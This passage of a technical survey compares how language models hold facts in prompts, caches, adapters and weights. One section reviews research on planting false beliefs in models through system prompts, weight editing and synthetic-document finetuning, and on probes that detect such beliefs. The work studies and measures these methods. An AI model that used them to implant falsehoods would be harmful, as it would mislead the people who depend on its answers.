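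Chunking can separate a claim from its correction. Suppose an early email sets a meeting for two o'clock, a later one moves it to five, and self-study puts them in different chunks. The model answers "two" with the first chunk in its prompt and "five" with the second. If the same question comes up equally often for both chunks, the Cartridge that minimises the KL loss gives each answer a probability of one half. A model with the whole archive in its prompt could identify the later email. Doc-to-LoRA has a similar problem if it processes the emails in different chunks, because it adds the two blocks much as the additive rule adds two messages.

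Better questions can reduce this loss but may not remove it, because even a request to summarise covers only the chunk in the prompt. When Eyuboglu and colleagues started conversations with five kinds of instruction, including requests to summarise or structure the material, accuracy on the patient records rose from 43.6 to 48.4 percent.

### The five questions for compiled documents

The claim about the meeting is in a cache after prompting or self-study, and in an adapter after the other two treatments. The model's original weights stay frozen in all four cases. Charakorn and colleagues call a document "internalized" when their hypernetwork outputs an adapter but not when it outputs a cache, although both outputs can encode the same fact.

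A forward pass produces the ordinary cache and the Doc-to-LoRA adapter, while gradient descent produces the Cartridge and the document LoRA. Despite this difference, Cartridges and Doc-to-LoRA are both trained to imitate the model with the text in its prompt. Zuo and colleagues' adapters are instead trained to predict written answers, and the Internalizer is trained to reproduce the document.

All four methods can reuse one stored state for every later query. The router in *Cartridges++* controls whether the model uses the Cartridge for a given question but does not change the Cartridge's contents.

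Anyone can save a cache or an adapter, share it with other users of the same model, and detach it to get the original model back. Neither form is inherently more permanent than the other. If a model with a Cartridge plans an afternoon around a five o'clock meeting, no text in the session mentions the time and no weight has changed, so the belief is neither in-context nor parametric as defined here. A document LoRA would make it a parametric belief, but one that ends when someone detaches the adapter. Doc-to-LoRA is again a borderline case, since the claim is in the weights but no training run ever included it. (Good answers to questions about a document also don't establish belief in the stricter sense, which requires the model to act on a claim when nobody asks about it.)

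Removing a whole document is easy if it has its own file. When Hardalov and colleagues left a patient's cache out of the set, accuracy on questions about that patient fell to between 27 and 31 percent, below the 37.5 percent the model scored with no documents. Removing one sentence from a Cartridge or a document LoRA requires discarding the generated conversations or questions that mention it and training again. With Doc-to-LoRA, a user can delete the sentence and generate a new block for its chunk in under a second. The other blocks can stay because the hypernetwork produced each one without seeing the deleted sentence. If another chunk repeats the claim, though, its block will still contain it.

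## The same facts in the prompt and in training

To believe a fact in the sense used here, a model should be able to draw inferences from it as well as answer direct questions about it. A model that believes a meeting is at five, for example, should also be able to say which meeting is at five, and that whoever attends will miss a call at a quarter past. Several groups have compared what ordinary transformers can infer from facts in the prompt with what they can infer from the same facts in training data.

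### The reversal curse

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues showed that language models finetuned on "A is B" often fail at "B is A", and called this failure the reversal curse. Some of their training sentences described invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". A model trained only on sentences that put the name first could not supply the name when given the description. They also noted briefly that models did better when the facts were in the prompt.

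Next-token prediction explains much of this. Consider the simplest possible language model, a table with one number $\Theta_{ij}$ for each ordered pair of tokens, which determines how likely $j$ is to follow $i$:

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{\exp(\Theta_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(\Theta_{im})}$$

Training on "A B" reduces $-\log p(B \mid A)$, which depends only on row $A$ of the table, so gradient descent raises $\Theta_{AB}$ and leaves $\Theta_{BA}$ unchanged. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves that the curse occurs in two simple models, one of them a one-layer transformer, and finds the same asymmetry in the weights of deeper transformers. In its experiments, the curse did not occur when the facts were in the prompt.

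### Reading the facts or training on them

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made this comparison systematically in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its prompt or as finetuning data. They scored its answers by comparing the probabilities it assigned to several candidates, so it had no chance to reason in writing first.

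| Test | Example | Facts in the prompt | Ordinary finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | Trained with the name first, tested on finding the name from the description | Nearly perfect | Near zero |
| Comparisons | "femp are more dangerous than glon", so glon are less dangerous than femp | Better than finetuning, by a smaller margin | Worse than the prompt |
| Syllogisms | All glon are yomp and all troff are glon, so all troff are yomp | Much better than finetuning | Above chance |

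The near-zero score on celebrities is worse than guessing, since each question had four candidate names. The training data also contained other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the finetuned model always chose one of those names. The score therefore reflects a strong bias toward them, and training may still have left some trace of the correct name.

A larger test used 110 categories of animals and objects with the real words replaced by invented ones. If "gruds" stands for dogs, "abmes" for mammals and "rony" for warm-blooded, the model might learn that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, and have to infer that gruds are rony. On rephrased facts, putting the data in the prompt worked slightly better than finetuning, and its advantage was larger on reversals and syllogisms. Using the prompt helped very little when the data gave only a category's parent and the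 model had to infer everything else. Finetuning alone did better than chance on these reversals, probably because related facts pointed to the same answer. A model that has learned that eagles have wings has some reason to associate them with birds, even if it has never seen "eagles are a type of bird".

Models sometimes made poor inferences even with the facts in the prompt. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, accuracy in this setting fell substantially. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on syllogisms with the facts in its prompt than after finetuning. For the largest data sets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, partly because longer prompts caused interference.

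They also improved finetuning by having a language model read the training data in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and conclusions, which they added to the finetuning data. The finetuned model then did about as well on the celebrities as the model with the facts in its prompt, and in many cases better on the larger test. The added text contained only information that the original facts implied. Weights can therefore hold the reversed facts, but ordinary finetuning had not put them there. The improvement is weaker evidence that finetuned models can make new inferences, because the added text may already contain the inference being tested.

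### Learned for one task, needed for another

Reversals may be one case of a more general limitation. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from experiments in which rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty and later, once hungry, rushed to food they had ignored. The paper argues that models trained by gradient descent mostly lack this ability. They learn what helps with the predictions their training requires, and use it later only if the new task resembles the old one or is associated with it.

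Suppose a model trains on "Plato taught Aristotle" followed by the question "Who did Plato teach?" It can later answer that question without the text, and it can answer "Who taught Aristotle?" with the text in its prompt. The prediction is that it will fail the second question without the text, even though it has learned the fact and can reverse a relation.

The same failure occurs in an experiment that doesn't require reversing a fact. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on 4,096 codebooks, each of which replaces 40 input symbols with output symbols. For some codebooks, certain pairs of symbols appeared in the definition but never in an example of encoding a message. The models could recite the definition, and they could encode messages with those pairs when the definition was in the prompt. When it wasn't in the prompt, their accuracy was close to zero.

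The proposed remedy is to retrieve the original text. In this experiment and a similar one on reversals, the context always included a relevant training document, along with some irrelevant ones. The model then did very well on both tests. A practical system would have to find the right document itself, which can be hard when the question is unlike anything in the text.

Retrieval worked well only because the model had also learned to use a text in this way. About an eighth of the training sequences in the reversal experiment contained a relation in both directions. Without them, the model with retrieval reached only about 12 percent on held-out reversals. A model's ability to use a claim in the prompt flexibly therefore depends partly on a skill stored in its slow weights.

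### One two-way fact or two one-way facts?

Changing what a model has to predict during training can remove much of the reversal curse without extra text. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested two such methods. One trains BERT, which reads in both directions, to fill in blanked-out words. The other gives Gemma 3 4B a sentence with some words blanked out, followed by the complete sentence, which it must predict one token at a time. On the celebrities, BERT got 86.4 percent of the reversals right and Gemma 45.0 percent, while ordinary next-token training left Gemma near zero. With both methods, accuracy fell to zero if the name was never blanked out during training, so the model had to be trained to predict the name from the description.

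Coda-Forno and colleagues then asked whether a model trained this way stores a fact once and uses it to answer in both directions. They compared the model's internal activations just before it answered the forward question with those just before it answered the reverse, and found them far apart. In Gemma, a linear classifier could not distinguish the change in activations between a fact and its reverse from the change between a fact and an unrelated one. They conclude that the model probably stores each direction separately, though they note that their tests could have missed a nonlinear connection. The activations also come just before different answers, so some distance between them would be expected even if the model stored the fact only once.

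Two separate entries are what one would expect from a matrix memory like the one in linear attention. Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular vectors of length one, for the name and the description. Storing the description under the name gives

$$W = b\,a^\top, \qquad W a = b, \qquad W b = b\,(a \cdot b) = 0.$$

To return the name for the description, the layer has to add a second product, $a\,b^\top$. An ordinary cache is also one-way, since queries are compared with keys and never with values. But a model that reads "Daphne Barrington is the director" can write the second entry in the same pass. At "director", an upper layer can take what lower layers have retrieved about the name and store it under a key for the description. So a claim in the prompt may also be stored as two one-way entries. If so, the model has learned to write both when it reads, while a gradient step on the next token strengthens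 only the direction being predicted.

### Reasoning before answering

A model that writes out its reasoning can recall a trained fact into its context and then draw inferences from it. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) tested how much this helps. They finetuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts, trained it on a few examples of suitable reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers.

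The model did about as well on some inferences that combine several facts, including syllogisms, as it did with the whole data set in its prompt. The skill also transferred to a second set of invented facts, which the model had seen only in finetuning. By contrast, adding written-out inferences about the first set to the training data did not measurably improve its performance on the second.

Reasoning helped much less with reversals that had no indirect route to the answer. When asked for the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken, the model listed names, recalled the description of each, and rejected an architect, a hoverboard racer and many others before it reached the right one. This strategy replaces the reverse question with many forward questions. It was more accurate than finetuning without reasoning, but its first-attempt accuracy was low and well below that with the facts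 in the prompt. The data contained only 120 names, and Chaudhry and colleagues had trained the model to produce them at random so that it could generate candidates. Searching through all the people a model has read about would be much harder.

Reasoning therefore closes most of the gap when it is clear from the question which trained facts to recall. A model asked "Are gruds warm-blooded?" can start by recalling what gruds are, but answering "Who taught Aristotle?" requires the association from Aristotle to his teacher, which training did not strengthen.

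### Reciting a fact and using it

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a LoRA adapter on each fact and merged it into the weights before starting the next. In one condition, the training data repeated a single statement in two formats. In the other, it consisted of 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

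Each answer received a lenient grade and a strict grade. For example, a model asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen might reply only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. The lenient grade accepts this because the fact is right, but the strict grade requires the conclusion that the vessel would melt. After training on the repeated statement, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones, so the model often recited a fact it failed to apply. After training on varied examples, the difference was 3 to 4 points.

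Some of the varied examples worked through consequences of the fact, which might have given the model the conclusions it needed. But training on 24 prompts that only asked the model to recall or restate the fact also reduced the difference, from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Repeating the single statement for eight times as many steps did not consistently improve the model's ability to apply the fact. So varying how the model has to produce the fact seems to matter even when training includes no examples of applying it.

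On the strict grade, after training on all twenty facts, the model correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the first nineteen if it had trained on repeated statements and 46 percent if it had trained on varied examples. To find out why, O'Neill and colleagues separately varied how they trained an original fact and the ten that followed it. Accuracy on the original fact was 44 to 48 percent when the later facts had varied examples and 7 to 9 percent when they had repeated statements. How they trained the original fact made no clear difference.

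Many of the lost facts were still partly present in the weights. When the model had been trained on a fact as a repeated statement but could no longer use it in any answer, the original statement typically kept 69 percent of the log-probability it had gained in training. Most of the wrong answers contained material from facts learned later.

The same model scored 91 percent on the lenient grade when its prompt contained only the relevant fact. That score is not directly comparable with the 46 percent on the strict grade after training on twenty facts, because the grades differ and the prompt never had to hold all twenty. Training on repeated statements also changed the weights more than training on varied examples did, so larger updates may explain some of the forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues could not rule out that the sequence of updates had damaged the model's abilities more generally.

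### Storage, training or access to the text

In these experiments, a fact in the prompt differs from a finetuned fact in several ways at once. The model stores it in a cache instead of the weights, has not been trained on it, and can still access the original wording when answering the question.

Where the facts are stored is the least convincing explanation. Weights support reversals when the training data include them, and a cache can fail in the same way as finetuned weights, as the Cartridge trained on raw text did. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) reports that other researchers have trained caches that match finetuning on reasoning tasks.

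The evidence better supports an explanation based on what the model is trained to predict. Coda-Forno and colleagues eliminated reversals just by never making the name a target. O'Neill and colleagues greatly improved the model's use of a fact by varying the examples while keeping the same loss function. The loss function is therefore only part of the explanation, since the training text also determines which predictions the model is trained to make.

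Access to the wording matters because a model with the text can work out an inference when a question requires it, whereas someone who compiles a document has to anticipate its uses. But access is not enough, as the 12 percent result with retrieval shows, and the model may not need the exact words. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes a small language model that keeps a compressed state for each earlier sentence. Given "The son of Michael is John", it came closer than GPT-2 to completing "The father of John is" correctly, even though GPT-2 could read every word. It did not fully solve the task, but the result suggests that a compressed record can support a reversal.

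The newer designs could separate these explanations. Cartridges keep the place of storage fixed while the training changes. Recurrent models and TTT layers keep only a compressed record of the text, so comparing them with a transformer trained on the same data would show how much access to the wording adds. TTT-E2E would be especially informative because it takes next-token gradient steps on the text it is reading. If those steps cause the reversal curse, the model should have trouble reversing a sentence once the sentence has left the attention window, though its outer training might prevent this. Given the model's pass-key results, the comparison would also need to use facts that it can recall in the forward direction.

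A literature search found no full set of reversal and syllogism tests on state-space models, TTT layers, Cartridges or generated adapters. The closest results are ordinary question-answering tests on adapters. *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (Derehag, 2026) compared Gemma 2 2B with a passage in its prompt and with an adapter that Doc-to-LoRA generated from it. Overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.882 with the prompt and 0.755 with the adapter. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) generates the whole adapter jointly instead of separately for each layer, and its model also did worse than one that reads the text.

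Derehag's analysis of the errors suggests that the adapter had stored information without reliably connecting it to the right question. Of the questions the model got right with the text but wrong with the adapter, 46 percent received an answer that belonged to another question about the same passage, compared with 10 percent for the model with neither text nor adapter. Even if the adapter contains every word of a claim, a model that gives it in answer to the wrong question does not hold it as a belief. But these were direct questions about the passage, so the errors don't show whether the model could use a correctly stored fact in a reversal or a syllogism.

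## False facts planted in prompts and in weights

Most of the facts in those experiments were about invented people, animals and materials, so they contradicted nothing the models had learned. A false claim about a subject the model has already learned about is a harder test, because the model can revert to the old claim when someone challenges the new one. Researchers have planted such claims in prompts and in weights, and compared how firmly the model maintains them and how it represents them internally.

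### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use the term *belief depth* for how closely a planted fact behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. They consider whether the model uses the fact in tasks that involve it indirectly, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations resemble those for true statements. The definition of belief used here covers only the first of these. The other two describe how the model holds the belief.

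They planted 24 false facts of varying plausibility, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were invented events from after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Others were false versions of earlier events, or technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane from the air. The least plausible contradicted basic knowledge, for example that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Each fact came with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of planting it:

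1. **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (text that the model reads before the conversation starts), and the researchers kept the most effective one.
2. **Direct weight editing.** A method called AlphaEdit changes a weight matrix so that the activation for a subject, such as the right temperature for baking cakes, retrieves a new answer.
3. **Synthetic document finetuning (SDF).** The model trained on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that presuppose the fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

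| Test | Prompting | Direct editing | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the fact in tasks and estimates | Succeeds, except on the least plausible facts | Mostly fails | Succeeds, except on the least plausible facts |
| Keeping it when told to reason from first principles | Large drop | Fails | Small drop |
| Keeping it in a debate with another model | Often gives it up | Fails | Usually keeps it |

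One false fact was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices based on Fibonacci numbers. When asked whether finance students should take psychology courses, both the prompted model and the SDF model recommended the courses and cited the invented research. The edited model never mentioned the research.

The prompted model gave up a false claim much more easily. In 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion protections from the state's constitution. With the opposite claim in its system prompt, the model answered that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 percent. When the user attributed that answer to a different model with false beliefs and asked what was wrong with it, the prompted model correctly answered that 59 percent had voted against the amendment.

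One would expect this if the prompt leaves the trained answer intact in the weights. But SDF also had the advantage of far more text, about 20 million tokens compared with one system prompt. Prompting worked better with added example exchanges in which the assistant had already asserted the false fact, but it was still less effective than SDF.

SDF had limits. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. But letting an SDF version of Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently weaken the planted beliefs. The model switched between the planted belief and the true one in at most 10 percent of its reasoning traces. Slocum and colleagues note that this may only be because nobody has trained models to question what they firmly believe.

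### Claims in the weights that the model does not believe

Storing a claim in the weights was not enough to make it deep. AlphaEdit, which writes a new answer into a matrix much as linear attention writes a value under a key, often planted one aspect of a fact but not the rest. This was a difficult test for AlphaEdit, which works best on short facts with a simple subject and answer, because the researchers had to break each story into many single-sentence edits.

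Gradient descent on text that asserts a false fact can also fail to make a model believe it. In one experiment, the training data were conversations in which the system prompt described false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the trained model did not believe them. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. In another experiment, every training document opened with a warning that it was fake and meant to make a model believe something false, but the model still came to believe all but the least plausible facts.

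The variety of the documents mattered too. With 40,000 documents in each case, paraphrases of one description worked about as well as varied documents when the model was asked about the fact directly, but much worse when it had to use the fact elsewhere. O'Neill and colleagues found a similar difference between reciting a fact and applying it.

### Truth probes

A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether the model represents a statement as true. Slocum and colleagues trained one on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the planted facts. After both prompting and SDF, the probe classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false for most facts. Such a probe therefore cannot distinguish claims planted in the prompt from claims planted in the weights, even though the model responds very differently when the two kinds of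 claim are challenged.

A stricter probe did find a difference. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not planted. They trained the probe on 59 of these facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. The only false facts the probe failed to detect were planted by SDF: all the events after the training cutoff and three of the five before it.

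Detecting a planted claim does not prove that the model disbelieves it. The generated training documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe relied partly on features for how normal a statement seems, so it may have been picking up the documents' style.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

An ordinary model has not learned to treat its prompt the way it treats its training data. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tested whether finetuning could change that. In their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, each training document follows a system prompt with a tag that contains the false fact the document presupposes. The model learns to predict the document but not the tag. In one example, the tag contains the claim that Jupiter's Great Red Spot has disappeared, and the document is an article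 mourning its loss.

The main version used Qwen3-8B and about half a million training examples covering 1,025 facts. Some examples had true facts in the tag, so that the model would not learn to associate the tag with falsehood. Others were ordinary conversations with an empty tag, an irrelevant fact or no tag. At test time, the researchers put a false fact in the tag that was not in the training data.

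They measured a belief rate, the share of answers that act on the fact without naming the tag or the system prompt as its source in either the answer or the model's written reasoning. On simple questions about unseen facts from the same generator as the training facts, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, it rose by about 0.1 for each tenfold increase. An appendix gives about 0.54 for answers without a citation after 100 facts, so the 0.65 may include some answers that cited the tag. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 facts to about 0.6 after 4,000.

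This one model used a tagged fact nearly as often as the SDF models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact, when it answered questions about the fact's consequences or made rough estimates. When a tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, the model calculated the company's age as 28 years and wrote that it remembered the founding date. In practical tasks such as debugging code, it cited the prompt far more often than the SDF models did.

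Events after the training cutoff were an exception in all of these tests. The model had no earlier information about them, so it tended to attribute the claim to the prompt. With ordinary SDF, where the claim came from training documents, the same lack of information had helped it blend in, and such events were the hardest for the strict probe to detect.

The belief rate counts an answer that cites the prompt as a failure. After the same kind of training, Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, acted on the tagged fact about 90 percent of the time, but at most 20 percent of its answers did so without citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger regard most of this behaviour as following the tag. By the behavioural definition used here, a model can believe a claim and also identify its source. The result therefore shows that the larger model kept track of the source, but does not show that it lacked the belief.

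### Holding a claim under pressure

Sutradhar and Roger tested whether models would hold to the tagged fact when challenged. They asked whether it was accurate, then objected that reliable sources contradicted it, and in a third message said that authoritative references proved the opposite. The original Qwen3-8B still asserted the false fact at the end of 0.6 percent of conversations, while the model trained with tags did so in 47 percent. Models finetuned on the individual fact resisted these challenges better than either, and also did better on questions that assumed the true fact.

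The tagged sentence was in the KV cache both before and after this training. The training changed only the slow weights that process the sentence, and this changed how the model treated the claim. Together with the failure of "pretend" training to plant beliefs, this suggests that the depth of a belief depends partly on what training has taught the model to do with a claim, not only on where the claim is stored.

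The resulting belief disappears without the tag, as other in-context beliefs do, but the model defends it more like something it learned in training. Whether the belief stays tied to the tag depends on the learning rate. At the rate Sutradhar and Roger chose, belief without the tag stayed at the original model's level. At two and four times that rate, the model asserted false facts even without the tag, which suggests that the documents had also planted those claims in the weights.

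To reduce citations further, they added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. Belief rates rose and matched those of ordinary SDF on some tests, and the share of conversations in which the model withstood both objections rose from 47 to 55 percent. But the reward was nearly the same as the measure, so they warn that the model could have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before. They used different kinds of questions for the main tests, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

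### Looking for signs that the model knows better

Because of this, Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's activations with a Jacobian lens, a fitted linear map that translates a middle layer's activations into the words they make more likely in the output. At each position, they counted how many of the ten strongest words meant "false", "mistaken" or something similar, in English or Chinese.

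The table gives the average count just after the model had read the tagged fact.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Average number of falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF | False, and the model had trained on it | 0.006 |
| SDF | False, and a different model had trained on it | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |

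The model trained with tags therefore showed no more sign of recognising a false fact than a true one. However, when the researchers put false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the trained models' counts were also low, at 0.31 to 0.34, compared with 1.74 for the original model. Inside the tag, their counts were almost zero. Most of the reduction occurred without the tag, so the training may have made the models less sceptical of system prompts in general.

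Finetuning might instead have changed how the models represent falsehood, so that the lens no longer detected it. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same results, which makes this less likely. But the count did not always predict how firmly a model held a particular fact. The two had no clear relationship before reinforcement learning, and afterward the model gave up facts with higher counts more often (the correlation between count and firmness was −0.37).

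### Side effects of planting a fact

Training on documents about things that don't exist can also affect whether a model labels other things as real. Sutradhar and Roger asked their models whether various things were "real or fictional" and measured the probability of each answer. They matched 24 invented names, such as the Ondari River and a mineral called orrenite, with real things of the same type.

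| Model | Average probability of "real" for real things | Average probability of "real" for invented things | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| SDF on one fact, average of 25 models | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

SDF on a single false fact made the models much more likely to accept unrelated made-up things as real, but did not change their confidence about real things. The version with tags had a much smaller effect. Neither method had much effect on how the models judged famous fictional things such as Hogwarts, which they already identified as fictional.

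A LessWrong post, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts*, reports a related loss. After SDF on one false fact, the gap between an 8-billion-parameter model's average scores for true and false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Here, most of the change came from lower scores for true statements, so the two studies may not have measured the same effect.

Planted facts can also come up where they don't belong. Slocum and colleagues found that a model finetuned on false claims about a drug for ALS mentioned the drug when asked for advice on a career in healthcare policy. The bias is also visible in a model's activations on unrelated text, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on fewer documents or mixing in more unrelated text reduces it. The Cartridges and generated adapters described earlier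 interfered with unrelated questions in a similar way, so this problem is not limited to claims stored in weights.

### How much evidence a belief is worth

Challenging a model shows whether a belief survives, but not how much evidence it should take to change it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, studied this with a problem that has an exact solution. A coin has an unknown chance of landing heads, and an ideal observer initially considers every chance equally likely. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, this observer gives the next toss a probability of heads of

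$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

One head in 2 tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give an estimated probability of heads of 0.5. If 12 of the next 16 tosses land heads, the first estimate rises to $14/20 = 0.70$, while the second rises only to $33/58 \approx 0.57$ because it was based on more evidence.

Li and colleagues measure this difference as a belief's weight, the number of new observations it is worth. They give a model evidence with a share $\pi$ of heads, add $m$ new tosses with a share $\kappa$ of heads, and fit the model's new prediction across many such cases:

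$$p_{\text{new}} = c + a\pi + S\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

The coefficient $a$ measures how much the old evidence still counts, and $S$ measures how much the new tosses count. For an ideal observer, $a = n/(n+m+2)$ and $S = m/(n+m+2)$, so $w = n$.

The study tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. The models received either a list of 64 coin tosses or a one-sentence summary giving the number of heads and tails. They then answered one of two questions that should give the same result: how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, or how likely heads was on the next toss. An ideal observer would score 64 in every cell of this table, which shows four of the models.

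| Model | List, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | List, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 8.7 | 27 | 25 |

Across all nine models, the same 64 tosses counted as 20 to 53 observations when listed and as 9 to 151 when summarized. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

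In a more direct test, Li and colleagues selected lists and summaries that had led a model to almost the same estimate, and added the same 16 new tosses to both. In five of the six models they ran themselves, the estimates then moved by different amounts. The form of the earlier evidence therefore affected how these models responded to the new tosses.

The effects differed again when a source reported the rate. When Llama-3.1-8B had to predict the next 100 tosses, it did not revise the reported rate after 16 new observations. When it had to predict only the next toss, it did revise the rate, but gave it as much weight as 54 observations. The other five models gave a reported rate as much weight as 11 to 288 observations when predicting the next 100 tosses.

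All of these were in-context beliefs, so models hold even claims in the prompt in different ways. Li and colleagues did not test finetuned beliefs, but they propose comparing two models finetuned to make the same prediction, one on examples of tosses and the other directly on the probability, to see whether both change their predictions at the same rate.

### Rereading the evidence or carrying it forward

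Li and colleagues suggest that the models keep no running count of the evidence and re-estimate its weight from the text each time they answer. When the researchers blocked later tokens in Llama-3.1-8B from attending to the first 48 tosses of a list, the belief kept only 29 percent of its weight. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they instead wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, even when they had miscounted. Sixty-four tosses in either form then had the weight of 58 to 67 observations.

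They also planted a belief with no supporting text by using a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that separates lists of coin tosses with many heads from those with few. Adding the vector once, at the last few tokens of a list, changed the predictions of two 8-billion-parameter models as much as a real difference between lists would have. After 16 new tosses, at most 12 percent of this effect remained in one model and 24 percent in the other, compared with 42 and 43 percent for beliefs based on real lists. An unrelated passage of the same length left the planted belief in place, so the new tosses had removed it.

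The planted belief lasted in Qwen3.8-27B, where 34 to 61 percent of it remained after 16 tosses, depending on where the researchers had added the vector, compared with 29 percent for a real list. Three of every four layers in this model carry a recurrent state instead of attending to earlier tokens. That could explain the result, since a change written into such a state can persist without any corresponding text in the context. But Qwen3.8-27B is also newer and larger than the other two models, and Li and colleagues had no suitable attention-only model of its size for comparison.

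None of the three studies reports a test on TTT layers, but the update rules described earlier suggest what to expect. Suppose a delta-rule memory stores each toss as 1 for heads or 0 for tails, always under the same key and with a write strength of 0.05. After 16 new tosses, $0.95^{16}$, or 44 percent, of the old value remains, and the new tosses determine the other 56 percent. The old value therefore counts as much as $16 \times 0.44/0.56$, or about 13, tosses, whether it came from 200 tosses or 200,000.

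A memory that averages everything stored under a key, such as linear attention with a second running sum, would give the old tosses their full weight. But averaging also gave the wrong time for the corrected meeting, while the delta rule gave the right one. Replacing an outdated fact and accumulating evidence require different write strengths. Real layers compute that strength from each token, so they could in principle be trained to do both. To match the average, a delta-rule memory has to lower its write strength as the evidence grows, which is roughly the change that helped Schnurr and colleagues' models with long tables.

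## Where a line could be drawn, tested on the cases

The six cases answer the five questions in different combinations.

| Case | Where is the claim? | What writes it? | Does one state serve every query? | How long does it last, and for whom? | Can someone remove one claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Fast-weight matrix | A fixed formula at each token | Yes, until the next token | One session, unless someone saves the matrix | By subtraction in a single layer with the additive rule, otherwise by rereading |
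| State-space models | Recurrent state | A fixed formula for a text, gradient descent for a trained starting state | Yes, until the next token | One session for a text, indefinitely for a saved starting state | By rereading or retraining |
| Prompt in a transformer | KV cache | The ordinary pass over the text | The cache does, but the exact weight patch does not | Usually one session | By deleting it and reprocessing the rest |
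| TTT layers | Weights of a small inner network | Usually gradient steps toward value vectors | Yes, until the next update | One text, unless someone saves the weights | Usually by starting again and rereading |
| Self-updating feed-forward layers | Feed-forward weights that training also set | Gradient descent on the next token, or a formula | Yes, until the next update | One text, because the program resets the weights | Usually by restoring an earlier copy and rereading |
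| Compiled documents | A saved cache or adapter | Gradient descent, or a forward pass through a second network | Yes | As long as someone keeps the file, for anyone who loads it | By retraining, or by regenerating one chunk |

In the standard design, any single entry in a row is enough to infer the rest. That isn't true here, so drawing a line between in-context and parametric belief requires choosing which property defines it. Seven properties are plausible enough to test.

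### Place of storage and writing procedure

Under the location rule, a claim is parametric if the numbers that carry it multiply later inputs as a weight matrix does, and in-context if they form a record of what the model has read. This rule can't classify linear attention, because its matrix does both. A narrower version counts only parameters set by training as weights, but TTT-E2E writes the text into feed-forward matrices that pretraining also set. With In-Place TTT, a program could keep the text's contribution in a separate matrix or add it to the pretrained one without changing the model's outputs. A Cartridge is also hard to classify, because it is a cache like ordinary context, but gradient descent filled it and no text in the session contains its contents.

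Under the procedure rule, gradient descent writes parametric beliefs and a forward pass writes in-context ones. The delta rule does both, because it takes a gradient step during the forward pass. A defender of the procedure rule therefore has to add that the descent must reduce the error in the model's final predictions, not only in one layer's memory. That puts linear attention and most TTT layers on the context side, where they seem to belong. But it also counts anything TTT-E2E reads as a parametric belief, even if the program discards the update an hour later. And it counts what a Doc-to-LoRA adapter stores as an in-context belief, even if a company loads the adapter for every customer for years. The two-by-two table of compiled documents showed that either procedure can fill either kind of store.

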